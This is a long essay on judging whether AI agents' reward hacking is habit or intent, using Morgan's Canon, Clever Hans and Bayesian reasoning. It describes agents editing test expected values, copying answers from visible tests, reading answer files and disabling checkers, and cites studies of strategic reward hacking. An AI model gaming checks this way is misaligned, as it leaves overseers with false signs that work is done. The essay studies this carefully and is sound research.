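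Sudden success is weak evidence of understanding when the act is simple. Thorndike accepted that an animal could learn a simple, well-defined act from a single success without reasoning, so he looked for sudden improvement only on complicated acts. Reading the Wordle answer file was also a simple act, and the models that kept doing it may have understood what the file was for or merely repeated what had worked. A sudden and lasting improvement on an exploit with many steps would be better evidence of understanding.

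Testing an agent in a slightly changed environment can show that its exploit depends on exact circumstances. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to train networks on Atari games, testing about 800 variants at each step. In one of three training runs on Q\*bert, the network finished the first level in a way that triggered a bug, which gave it almost unlimited points. It scored nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. But when the researchers slightly varied the start of the game, the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 trials. A player who understood the bug would presumably have triggered it more often.

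Successful transfer is harder to interpret. The models that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to cheat at arithmetic puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming problems, by copying answers from the visible tests or returning fixed values. They had therefore learned something more general than how to edit one file. But Thorndike's cats, after escaping from one box by clawing, were also more inclined to claw at things in the next box and less inclined to squeeze through gaps. A general tendency to interfere with the checks could spread between tasks in the same way, without the agent working out what each act would achieve.

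The most useful test is often to stop rewarding the exploit and see whether, and how quickly, the behaviour changes. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one of their models got enough reward from solving them honestly that it never went back to rewriting the tests. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back to rewriting the tests sooner. The models' behaviour changed with the rewards, as a purposeful agent's would, but through repeated updates to their weights. If an agent with fixed weights abandons an exploit as soon as it reads that the scorer has changed, new training cannot explain the switch. Earlier training might still have taught it to respond to such notices, so the investigator should also try changes that the agent is unlikely to have seen before.

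### Planning is also a search

An agent that plans is also searching. It considers several actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Search and purpose can therefore occur together, although the table presents them as alternatives.

A program by Tom Murphy shows that a simple search can produce an exploit that looks planned. The program watches a person play a video game, finds values in the game's memory that tend to rise as the person makes progress, and then looks for button presses that raise them. Before committing to a move, it tries dozens of possible continuations on a saved copy of the game. The blog post *Level 1 of Super Mario Bros. is easy with lexicographic orderings* reports that the program played Tetris badly, paused the game just before losing, and never resumed.

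GenProg kept variants that had already scored well, whereas Murphy's program selected the pause after simulating what would follow. In that limited sense, it chose the pause to keep the memory values up. It found the pause entirely by search, and it had no representation of Tetris as a game it could lose or of a player who might object. A goal-directed explanation can therefore be correct without implying much understanding.

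Language models can also compare options before acting. In the test-file example, the agent might consider repairing the library, reporting the two failures or editing the expected values, and then edit the values. Its transcript would contain no failed commands because the search took place in its reasoning. The agent would have found the edit by search and also chosen it as a means of passing the tests.

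Habits fall somewhere between random search and planning. Thorndike's experienced cats did not move at random, since earlier successes had changed what they tried first, but he saw no sign that they were considering the mechanism. Something similar may happen in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents in simple grid worlds, found that models settled on strategies that earned reward early and so never discovered the safe one. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative forum post from 2026, suggests that training can produce a general habit of never giving up. If a training task includes no simulated user the agent can tell that it is stuck, the agent can earn reward only by continuing to work. An agent with this habit would keep trying things until something passed, whether or not it planned to cheat.

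Other evidence suggests that prediction helps guide the search. In experiments on programming tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible reward hacking only in models that could also predict what the scorer would accept. Blind trial and error would not depend on that ability. The result does not establish that the models used their predictions to choose each exploit, since more capable models may be better at both predicting and hacking. However, *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models and not in weaker ones.

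Asking where the search took place and what guided it is more useful than asking whether an exploit came from search or from purpose. Comparing a model with an otherwise similar one that had less reinforcement learning helps show where the search took place. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks. The model with more reinforcement learning used exploits 13.9% of the time, against 0.6% for the other, which suggests that much of the search had happened in training.

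That comparison does not show what caused a particular edit to a test file. The same edit could have resulted from chance, past rewards, a remembered example or a prediction that the tests would pass. The edit was intentional only if such a prediction helped cause it.

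## Why prefer the simpler explanation?

Often nobody can tell whether an agent acted partly because it predicted the result. Psychologists who study animals have a rule for such cases, Morgan's Canon, against attributing behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published it in 1894, after years of arguing with George Romanes about what stories of clever animals could prove.

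### From anecdotes to a rule

Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882) surveyed the evidence for intelligence in animals from amoebae to apes. Most of it came from people who happened to see an animal do something clever. Romanes was more careful than his later reputation suggests. *Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 2019) points out that he had rules for selecting anecdotes and rarely accepted the witnesses' own interpretations. When one witness thought that ants burying their dead were holding a funeral, Romanes attributed the burials to an instinct that kept the colony clean. But he felt obliged to quote his witnesses in full, and later psychologists ridiculed him for this witness's interpretation.

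Morgan objected that the reports mixed observation with inference. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, describe an example from Morgan's 1886 article. An orangutan had untied three knots that made a rope too short to reach a key, and the witness reported that it recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". The witness saw the untying but inferred the recognition, and another observer might not have. The writer of an incident report would make the same mistake by stating that an agent "tampered with the tests to hide its failure" when the transcript shows only that the agent changed two expected values and the writer has inferred the purpose.

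In 1886, Morgan doubted that a science of animal minds was possible, because people can check their guesses about one another by talking but can't do this with a dog. He became more optimistic in the early 1890s. A correspondent, T. Mann Jones, questioned what Morgan had written about the inborn knowledge of young birds, so Morgan hatched chicks in his study and watched them. They pecked at things almost immediately, but had to learn to pick up food skilfully and to avoid caterpillars that tasted bad. He came to think that experiments could reveal the processes behind a behaviour, especially if they followed the behaviour as it developed.

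By then Morgan distinguished three levels of mental process. Instinct is inherited, intelligence is learning from experience by association, and reason is understanding how a means produces its end. Suppose a dog learns to enter a river further upstream, which offsets the current. Romanes would have said the dog understood what the current does to a swimmer. Morgan thought it might only have learned that one starting point led to mud and another to a good landing place.

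In the 1894 edition of his textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan ruled out explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" could explain it. In 1903 he reworded the rule to refer to "processes", since "faculty" suggested that the mind had separate compartments. He also added that the rule allows a higher explanation "if we already have independent evidence" that the higher process occurs in the animal.

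### The terrier at the gate

Morgan's best-known example is his fox terrier, Tony. When Tony wanted to go out into the road, he put his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifted it and waited for the gate to swing open. A visitor would probably have credited him with a plan. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reproduces a version of the passage in which Morgan imagined the reasoning a visitor might attribute to the dog, beginning with "Why does that gate remain shut?"

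But Morgan had watched the habit develop. At first, Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate for three or four minutes, putting his head between the railings in one place after another to look at the road. He had often gone out through the gate and could have seen Morgan lift the latch, but he paid the gate no special attention. Eventually he happened to look out under the latch, and his head lifted it. He pulled back and had begun to look out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open and ran out.

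After that, Morgan waited for Tony to open the gate himself. The dog tried fewer wrong places each time, but took about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks to go straight to the right one. Morgan recalled in *The Animal Mind* that Tony used the trick for the rest of his life, but never learned to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head, even with biscuits as a reward. Morgan now said, more cautiously, that Tony aimed to get out but had not at first discovered how. He also insisted that a single observation, however exact, is not enough to interpret an animal's behaviour.

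The slow start shows how Tony acquired the trick, but not what he understood once he had learned it. Morgan's experiments with a rubber ball are better evidence of that. He threw the ball into a corner so that it bounced to the left, and within a few days Tony had learned to take a short cut to meet it. When Morgan threw it so that it bounced to the right, Tony ran left as before and searched for eleven minutes without finding it.

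For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to those three weeks is the record of training, including any earlier versions of the model that the developer saved. Because Wu and Tang had this record, they could see their models rewrite the tests, give up, and later return to rewriting them. An investigator who has only the transcript of one task is in the same position as the visitor.

### What the Canon permits

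Many textbooks present Morgan's Canon as a rule to choose the simplest explanation. Thomas found this reading in 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005. But Morgan accepted that reason is often the simpler explanation of a clever act, and wrote that simplicity is "no necessary criterion of its truth". He pointed out that a sudden rift would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than slow erosion by a river. The Canon prefers the "lower" explanation, by which Morgan meant lower on a scale of mental processes. "The agent wanted the tests to pass" is a shorter explanation than a history of thousands of rewarded attempts, but the history is lower on that scale.

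The Canon also does not imply that animals lack higher processes. Morgan believed that animals probably could not reason, but he thought experiments should settle the question, and he readily credited them with expectations. He discussed a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and always lost it in a drain at the end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit. Another writer had concluded that the dog knew a straight line was shorter than a curve. Morgan thought the dog only needed to expect the rabbit to be at the drain.

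Yet a dog that runs to the drain because it expects to catch a rabbit there is choosing a means to an end. Similarly, an agent that edits a test file because earlier attempts have led it to expect a pass intends the exploit, even though Morgan would call the process intelligence rather than reason. Morgan's Canon therefore does not always favour the search explanation over the goal-directed one. But if a learned expectation would explain the edit equally well, the Canon does count against adding that the agent understood why the edit worked or knew that the developer would object.

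The exception for independent evidence needs care when applied to a single incident. Steward's *Morgan's Canon* (2018) explains that Morgan's rule was about types of behaviour, such as web-spinning in spiders. Morgan thought that once researchers knew an animal had both a higher and a lower process, it was of "comparatively little general moment" which one produced a particular act. In an incident investigation, which process produced the act is the main question. Some models can predict what a scorer will accept, so the Canon does not forbid explaining their exploits by prediction. But a model with that ability may still have acted from habit in a given incident. Thomas's chapter *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (1998) gives a stricter version that suits incidents better, requiring compelling evidence both that the animal could use the higher process and that it did.

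### The argument from human bias

One argument for the Canon is that each of us knows only one mind directly, so we interpret other minds in terms of our own. Human-like explanations therefore come to us easily whether or not they are true. Since other minds may work differently, that ease is not evidence for an explanation, and we should check whether something less human could have produced the same behaviour.

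Morgan illustrated the problem with an imaginary chronometer that can think and wants to understand other timepieces without opening them. It would conclude that they all run on a mainspring, because it has never come across a clock driven by falling weights. This would be true of other chronometers but not of a weight-driven kitchen clock.

Historians disagree about whether Morgan meant the Canon mainly as a protection against this error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes that reading as the main alternative to treating the Canon as a principle of parsimony, and reports Thomas's objection that Morgan's own method relied on introspection and analogy with humans. But the argument doesn't depend on what Morgan meant. A researcher can use human motives to think of possible explanations and still want more evidence than a resemblance to human behavior before accepting one.

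This argument applies at least as strongly to AI agents, because it is about the people doing the interpreting. The premise that the other mind may work differently is also safer for a language model than for a dog, which shares much of our brain structure and ancestry. Models also produce the kind of language that Morgan wanted as a check on his guesses about animals. In his story, however, two chronometers can use an extra pair of hands to signal their inner workings to each other only if those workings are alike. A model trained on human writing can give the reason a human would give for an edit, even if it didn't arrive at the edit the way a human would.

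The argument shows that first impressions are unreliable, but it does not make the lower explanation more likely. Critics of the Canon add that observers can also be biased against seeing a mind where there is one.

### The lower explanation as a default

Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, defends the Canon as a starting point for research. She asks why a driver moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned script for traffic lights, or may have learned that other drivers honk at anyone who stays put. All three produce the same behaviour. She recommends accepting the most general mechanism that could reasonably explain it until further tests rule that mechanism out.

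The general mechanism is the null hypothesis, which researchers must reject before they can claim anything more. Karin-D'Arcy's reason for this choice is partly practical. Studies of apes use few animals, and other researchers seldom repeat them, so the studies often lack the statistical power to reject whatever hypothesis they start from. If researchers start by assuming that apes think as people do, that assumption will tend to survive by default.

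She also criticises the argument from analogy, which holds that if an animal behaves as we do, the same mental process probably causes the behaviour. The primatologist Frans de Waal defends this reasoning for chimpanzees, because otherwise we would have to suppose that evolution had produced similar behaviour in two different ways. His defence does not apply to language models, which do not share our descent. Because they learn from human writing, we have reason to expect human-like output, but much less reason to expect the same process behind it.

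The case for a default explanation carries over only partly to AI. Researchers treat associative learning as basic in animals largely because nearly all vertebrates have it, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that the Canon is most useful where there is good evidence that the species has the simpler capacity. There is similar evidence for habit in a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, because the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. For a model with little of this training, a trick recalled from its training text may be the better default. Investigators therefore have to choose the default based on what is known about the particular model.

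Small samples are less of a problem, because a developer can rerun a task thousands of times. But if a test can't distinguish a habit from a choice, repeating it gives no reason to abandon the simpler explanation. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich note that Morgan wavered between treating the higher explanation as unsupported and accepting the lower one as true. They think his main purpose was to encourage more experiments.

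Preferring the simpler explanation also carries risks for AI that Morgan did not have to consider. Replying to the complaint that his rule was ungenerous to animals, he wrote that misjudging a neighbour's motives could do grave social wrong, whereas underrating an animal had no comparable practical consequences. Underrating an AI agent with access to a company's systems could have serious consequences if the agent is deliberately evading oversight. The developer can reasonably take precautions in case the agent is doing this, without asserting that it is.

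### The argument from evolution

Morgan himself justified the Canon on evolutionary grounds. He expected natural selection to enlarge or reduce each mental faculty according to what a species needed, so a dog might surpass us in one and lack another entirely. Some of his contemporaries held that any faculty found in humans must exist in every animal, at least in rudimentary form. Morgan replied that higher faculties could have evolved out of lower ones, in which case some animals would still be at the earlier stage. Nobody should assume, without good reason, that a given animal had gone beyond it.

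Philosophers have generally considered this argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, although their main aim is to locate the argument within Morgan's wider theory and not to defend the Canon. They identify two premises:

- An organism that has a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one.
- A new mental faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage.

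Some made-up numbers show what each premise contributes. Suppose that 60 species can learn by association, that 20 of them can also reason, and that any of the 60 could learn to open a latch. If we see an animal from one of these species open a latch, the chance that its species can reason is one third. The first premise guarantees only that reasoners are no more common than learners, so it would also allow 50 of the 60 species to reason, which would raise the chance to five sixths. The second premise gives a reason to expect the lower figure, because reason would evolve only where it let an animal do something useful that association did not. Association is enough to open a latch, so opening one does not suggest that the species has evolved reason. Even then, the argument is about which faculties a species has, and it can't establish which one an individual used if it has both.

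*Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) observes that rules preferring explanations by lower processes depend on strong assumptions about which minds exist and how they evolved. Those assumptions fail for language models. Developers usually train a model on text before they train it by reinforcement, so it may be able to write out a plan for getting round a test before any reward has given it a habit of doing so. Calling text prediction the lower process wouldn't help us choose between explanations, because text prediction is involved in everything a language model does.

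The second premise partly carries over to AI models, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what earns a better score. But a model also brings to each task abilities it acquired by learning to predict text on every subject, whether or not the task requires them. So the fact that a simple habit would have been enough to pass the tests is not evidence that the model acted without a plan.

Biologists have to infer how an animal's faculties evolved, but a developer can often look up how a model was trained. If the records show that edits to test files became common over thousands of rewarded attempts, they directly support the habit explanation, with no need to rank minds as higher or lower. That explanation loses much of its support if none of the training tasks had a test file that the model could edit.

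## What is wrong with preferring the simpler explanation?

Outside investigators seldom have a model's training records. If they rely on Morgan's Canon instead, they have to rank mental processes as higher or lower, and many philosophers think this misleads researchers. Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon* that animal psychology does not need any current version of the rule.

He distinguishes a conservative version, under which researchers should accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data, from a restraining version, under which they should only refrain from accepting the higher one yet. An investigator applying the conservative version to the test-file edit would report that the agent acted from habit, while one applying the restraining version would report only that nobody has shown that the agent chose the edit.

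Fitzpatrick suspects that many researchers who state the conservative version really follow the restraining one. The philosopher Marta Halina (2026) describes a survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, which also found that their views of the Canon differed from those attributed to them in the literature. Some of the objections may therefore apply more to what researchers write than to what they do.

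### Which process is lower?

Morgan's Canon requires a scale from lower to higher processes, but researchers distinguish lower from higher in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, they have used the Canon to separate sensory from conceptual reasoning, stimulus and response from conscious thought, and associative from non-associative learning. The same process can be lower by one of these contrasts and higher by another.

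Associative learning, the usual candidate for the lower process, may not be very simple. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that traditional associative models cannot explain even the standard conditioning experiments. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful enough form of association could explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning. If so, those tests can't rule association out, and we learn little about what the animal can do by accepting association as the explanation.

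The word "habit" is similarly uninformative about a language model. To change the two expected values, the agent has to find the test file, work out what the broken code returns and write those numbers in the right places. Training may have reinforced that routine. Calling it a habit describes how the agent acquired it, but not how much prediction it involves.

Defenders of the Canon can reply that at least one scale has a clear order. Sober explains in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that a first-order mental state is not about any mental state, while a second-order state is about a first-order one. A dog's belief that there is a bone in the backyard is first-order, and his belief that his owner sees him digging is second-order. In the test-file example, representing that the edit will make the suite pass is first-order, and representing that the developer wants working code is second-order.

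Sober assumes that anything with second-order states also has first-order ones, so an animal can never be more likely to have second-order states than first-order ones, whatever the evidence. Similarly, if there is a 60% chance that the agent chose an edit as a means, there is at most a 60% chance that it did so and also knew that the developer would object.

But this does not justify the Canon, as Sober shows by comparing minds to a basket of apples. The basket is always at least as likely to contain one or more apples as two or more. It may still be more likely to contain exactly two than exactly one, depending on how people fill baskets. Similarly, most agents that choose to edit a test may also know that the developer would object. Sober concludes that a general preference for lower explanations is a claim about prior probabilities and needs evidence, such as data on how common each kind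 of mind is.

### One goal or twenty habits

Researchers often defend the Canon as an application of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. But different kinds of simplicity can favour opposite conclusions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which people removed food if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzees adapted by choosing actions that the people could not see. They may have formed beliefs about what the people saw, or merely learned how to respond to the people's behaviour.

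*Snipping or Editing?* sets out the sceptics' case for the second account. On both accounts, the chimpanzee observes another's behaviour, forms beliefs about it and acts, but the first account adds a belief about the other's mind. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that assuming this extra step neither explains more nor makes the explanation simpler. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied that the sceptics need a new behavioural rule for each experimental result, whereas a single ability to read minds explains them all. The sceptics' explanation of each experiment has fewer steps, but they need more explanations than their opponents to cover all the experiments.

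Suppose an AI agent exploits twenty environments, editing tests in one, copying a stored answer in another and switching off a checker in a third. A single goal, such as getting a high score, could explain all twenty acts, while an explanation without it might need twenty habits. But an agent with that goal must be able to recognise what would raise its score in each environment, which is harder than repeating any one habit.

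Whether a million blind attempts are a simpler explanation than one plan also depends on what we count. The attempts require only a process that varies the agent's actions and strengthens whatever earns a reward, but the plan requires far fewer events. An investigator without training records who explains the test-file edit by past attempts also has to assume that the model practised similar tasks and earned rewards for similar edits. Fitzpatrick similarly points out that an associative explanation of an animal's behaviour may require more assumptions about its earlier experience.

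Sober proposes a more exact measure from statistics, which counts the adjustable numbers, or parameters, in a model. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general conditions, the following score is an unbiased estimate of how well a model will predict new data:

*score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of parameters*

Suppose a developer runs each of the twenty environments 100 times. A one-goal model might use a single exploit rate for all of them, while a twenty-habit model would use a separate rate for each. The twenty-habit model always fits at least as well, but it has 19 more parameters, so it scores better only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 19. If the agent uses exploits on 28% of runs in half the environments and 32% in the other half, separate rates raise the log-likelihood by about 2, so the one-goal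 model scores better. If the rates are 10% and 50%, separate rates raise it by about 200, so the twenty-habit model scores better.

This comparison can show whether a single rate is enough, but not what produces it. A general habit of tampering with checks could also produce the same rate everywhere. Conversely, an agent with one goal might exploit some environments more often because their loopholes are easier to find. Sober adds that the score estimates predictive accuracy, so a model known to be false can score better than a true one. Predictive accuracy may be enough for a developer who wants to forecast exploits, but not for an investigator who wants to know what caused a particular edit.

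### The opposite error

The Canon guards against seeing a mental state that isn't there, but not against missing one that is. *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (Andrews and Huss, 2014) calls missing a mental state "anthropectomy", from the Greek for "human" and "cut out". Sceptics about animal minds often treat it as the lesser error, because psychologists learn early in their training that a false positive is worse than a false negative.

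In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss argue that this treats two kinds of false negative as one. Suppose an animal has an ability that an experiment fails to detect. A researcher who reports only that the experiment found no evidence of it has missed a truth but said nothing false. A researcher who reports that the animal lacks the ability has made a false claim, which is no better than wrongly crediting an animal with an ability. They point out that leading sceptics do deny abilities outright. A 2008 paper by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli says that nonhuman animals "didn't (and still don't) get it", referring to a form of abstract thought.

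An incident report can make the same mistake by moving from "we found no evidence that the agent knew the developer would object" to "the agent did not know". The investigators of Kimi K2 Thinking avoided it by reporting only that they lacked substantial evidence of misalignment.

Sceptics can answer that every statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which stands until the data reject it. Bausman and Halina (2018) reply in *Not Null Enough* that the design and mathematics of a statistical test justify this special treatment, and that calling a hypothesis "null" because it is simple does not justify it. If a developer reruns a task 200 times with a warning and 200 times without, "the warning makes no difference" is a proper null hypothesis, because the developer can calculate how far apart the two exploit rates are likely to be by chance. The developer can't do a comparable calculation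 for "the agent acted from habit" until someone specifies the habit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that it may also be circular to treat association as the default explanation because so many animals have it. If researchers credit association whenever the data leave the question open, association will seem more widespread than it is. Similarly, a company that records every ambiguous exploit as a trained habit will eventually seem to have evidence that nearly all exploits are trained habits.

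Defaulting to the simpler explanation can also discourage research. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time, the simpler explanation was that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that the dance language might have gone undiscovered if von Frisch had accepted that explanation at the start.

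Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, proposes keeping null hypotheses but choosing them based on relevant empirical and theoretical information instead of parsimony. Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, contrasts this proposal with Fitzpatrick's evidentialism, which uses no defaults.

Defenders of the Canon have one good reason to keep a rule that favors lower explanations, which is that people may be biased toward higher ones. In a classic 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes as doing human things such as fighting or chasing. If people over-attribute mental states much more often than they miss them, the rule could make them more accurate overall. Fitzpatrick answers that twentieth-century psychologists were just as capable of accepting lower explanations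 on poor evidence, because they were so anxious to avoid anthropomorphism.

### Holding agents to an inflated standard

The definition of a mental ability can also be biased. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to judge animals by an exaggerated idea of what people can do. For example, chimpanzees respond well to what others can see when competing for food, but largely fail to when cooperating. Some sceptics conclude that chimpanzees lack a theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others) because, they argue, a real theory of mind would work in every kind of situation. But Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, concedes that people don't rely on such an abstract ability in most everyday interactions.

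Buckner's remedy comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that if people and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both. In practice, this means using criteria that apply fairly to both and being as sceptical about people as about animals.

If a tired programmer changed a test's expected value so that she could go home, we would say that she did it on purpose, even if she did this only some of the time, gave inconsistent reasons and never considered the library's users. The same three facts about an agent therefore don't rule out that it intended to edit the tests.

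Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two related mistakes about language models. People may overlook an incidental factor that stops a model from displaying an ability it has, or dismiss a model's way of doing something because people do it differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a factor, in which a model can't answer a test question in the required format but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Likewise, an agent that gives a garbled explanation of its edit may still have predicted what the edit would do.

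Lowering the standard makes it easier to be fooled. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes image-recognition networks that sometimes outperformed people at identifying objects. Their accuracy collapsed on images with changes too small for a person to notice, because they relied mostly on superficial features such as textures. Buckner's principle allows for such checks, as long as researchers are equally willing to question people's abilities. He also accepts that there may be a principled case for a human-level standard when a term comes from human psychology, but he objects to setting the standard above what people ordinarily do.

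### Evidentialism

Under evidentialism, researchers should endorse an explanation of an animal's behaviour only if the evidence gives them reason to prefer it to any rival, "whether this be lower or higher" on the psychological scale. An investigator would need evidence to say that an AI agent acted from habit, just as they would to say that it chose the exploit. Evidence can include anything relevant, such as an animal's brain, habitat and close relatives. For an AI agent, it would include the agent's training and the behaviour of similar models.

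The rule also lets an investigator conclude that the evidence does not yet settle the question. This is probably the right conclusion if all we have is the transcript of the test-file edit. Under the conservative Canon, we would attribute the edit to habit without knowing whether habit caused it.

Evidentialism does not require certainty. Fitzpatrick notes that scientists can almost never rule out every alternative, so it is excessive to demand data that nobody could interpret another way. They have to judge which explanation is more plausible overall.

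Karin-D'Arcy defends the Canon as a way to press psychologists to design better experiments. Fitzpatrick asks why only researchers who favour higher explanations should face this pressure, since those who favour lower ones also need good experiments. His own rule doesn't include a method for calculating how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another, but probability theory does.

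### Weighing the evidence

An investigator can start with the odds of each explanation before considering a piece of evidence, and then update them:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under the other.

Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that an agent chose an exploit rather than finding it by blind search. These odds might come from earlier incidents with similar agents, if later experiments showed that one in five had been a choice. Only one of the agent's 50 possible actions would work, and the agent took it on its first try. Blind search would do this with probability 1/50, or 0.02. Suppose an agent that chooses actions for their results would do it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25, so the posterior odds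 are 25 to 4, and the probability that the agent chose the exploit is 25/29, or about 86%.

Here, a strong preference for the lower explanation would mean a lower prior probability of intent. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence gives odds of 25 to 99, or about 20%. If the agent then succeeds on its first try at a quite different exploit, and this evidence is independent of the first and equally strong, the odds rise to 625 to 99, or about 86%. Expressing the preference as a number shows how much evidence would overcome it, which the Canon does not specify.

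This calculation does not apply if someone picked out the run because it was striking. If we learn only that at least one of *n* independent runs contained a first-try success, the likelihood of that evidence is 1 − 0.98^*n* under blind search, and 1 − 0.5^*n* if the agent chooses its actions for their results on every run.

| Number of runs | At least one first-try success, if chosen | At least one, if blind search | Likelihood ratio | Probability of choice, from a prior of 20% |
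|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.2 | 22% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 20% |

With 1,000 runs, at least one first-try success was nearly certain under either explanation, so the striking transcript does not help us decide between them. The total number of first-try successes would help, because we should expect about 500 if the agent was choosing and about 20 if it was searching blindly. An investigator should therefore ask for the results of every run.

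Selective reporting is a problem in animal research too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey of 210 comparative psychologists in which the median respondent had published or expected to publish 80% of their studies. Twenty-nine respondents gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing.

The result also depends heavily on how we specify each explanation. If the agent could see that only five of the 50 actions were relevant, a random pick among those five would succeed with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio would fall to 2.5 and the probability of choice to about 38%. If there were 500 equally likely options instead, the same success would raise the probability of choice to about 98%.

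Ruling out blind search does not establish choice, because the agent may have acted from a trained habit. Suppose choice has a prior probability of 20%, and blind search and habit have 40% each. If habit would also produce the exploit on the first try with probability 0.5, then after a first-try success the probabilities are about 32% for choice, 3% for blind search and 65% for habit. The success nearly rules out blind search, but habit, the other form of the search explanation, is now about twice as probable as choice.

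A vague explanation is compatible with any act, whether it is "the agent had learned some habit that led to this act" or "the agent wanted something that this act would bring about". Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers make this complaint about chimpanzee research, arguing that sceptics can "predict" a new finding only after it appears, by adding another behavioural rule. An investigator who fills in the details of a habit or a goal after seeing an exploit can likewise make the exploit look almost certain. But an explanation that would have fitted any of the 50 actions equally well gives each of them a probability of only 0.02, the same as blind search.

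Investigators can guard against this by writing down what each explanation predicts before they rerun the task. The psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend looking at an animal's errors and limits as well as its successes, because too many explanations can account for the successes alone. Suppose the tests fail because a software package is missing, so changing the expected values cannot help. An agent with a habit of editing tests might change the values anyway, but one that edits tests only to pass them would be less likely to do so.

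## Which experiments separate purpose from habit in animals?

Psychologists who study animals have long compared explanations by changing one feature of a task and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A famous early case is the 1904 investigation of Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed able to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Hans, a horse, answered questions by tapping his hoof, and he appeared to read, count, add and know the calendar. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to do these things. A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test the horse (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013).

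In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared how the horse answered when the questioner knew the right answer and when the questioner did not. To test reading, he held up number cards so that only Hans could see them. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum.

| Test | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
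|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Hans faced the same kinds of problem in both conditions, so the results rule out that he was reading or adding by himself. The exceptions also had ordinary explanations. In one series, Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers.

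Von Osten thought that Hans could hear questions a person spoke only inwardly, but Pfungst concluded that von Osten's own expectations had produced the evidence for this. When von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for example with thick ear-muffs, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong, and when he let it through, Hans got all 28 right. When Pfungst repeated these tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked, and did just as well when nobody had asked the question, even inwardly.

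He next tested sight by fitting Hans with large blinders. The questioner stood where the horse could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and set the same problem again. Hans got 6% of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them does not explain the failures.

The size of the blinders mattered. Pfungst had earlier used a smaller pair, and in 39 of 108 tests with them he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner would have concluded that he did not need to see him to answer correctly.

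Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without meaning to, and he stopped.

Public interest in calculating horses continued after Pfungst's experiments, and Karl Krall taught other horses at Elberfeld. Critics later raised a similar worry about cues in studies of apes that had learned to use signs. Pfungst's experiments show what Hans was responding to, but not whether he responded out of habit or because he expected to gain something.

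### A belief and a desire

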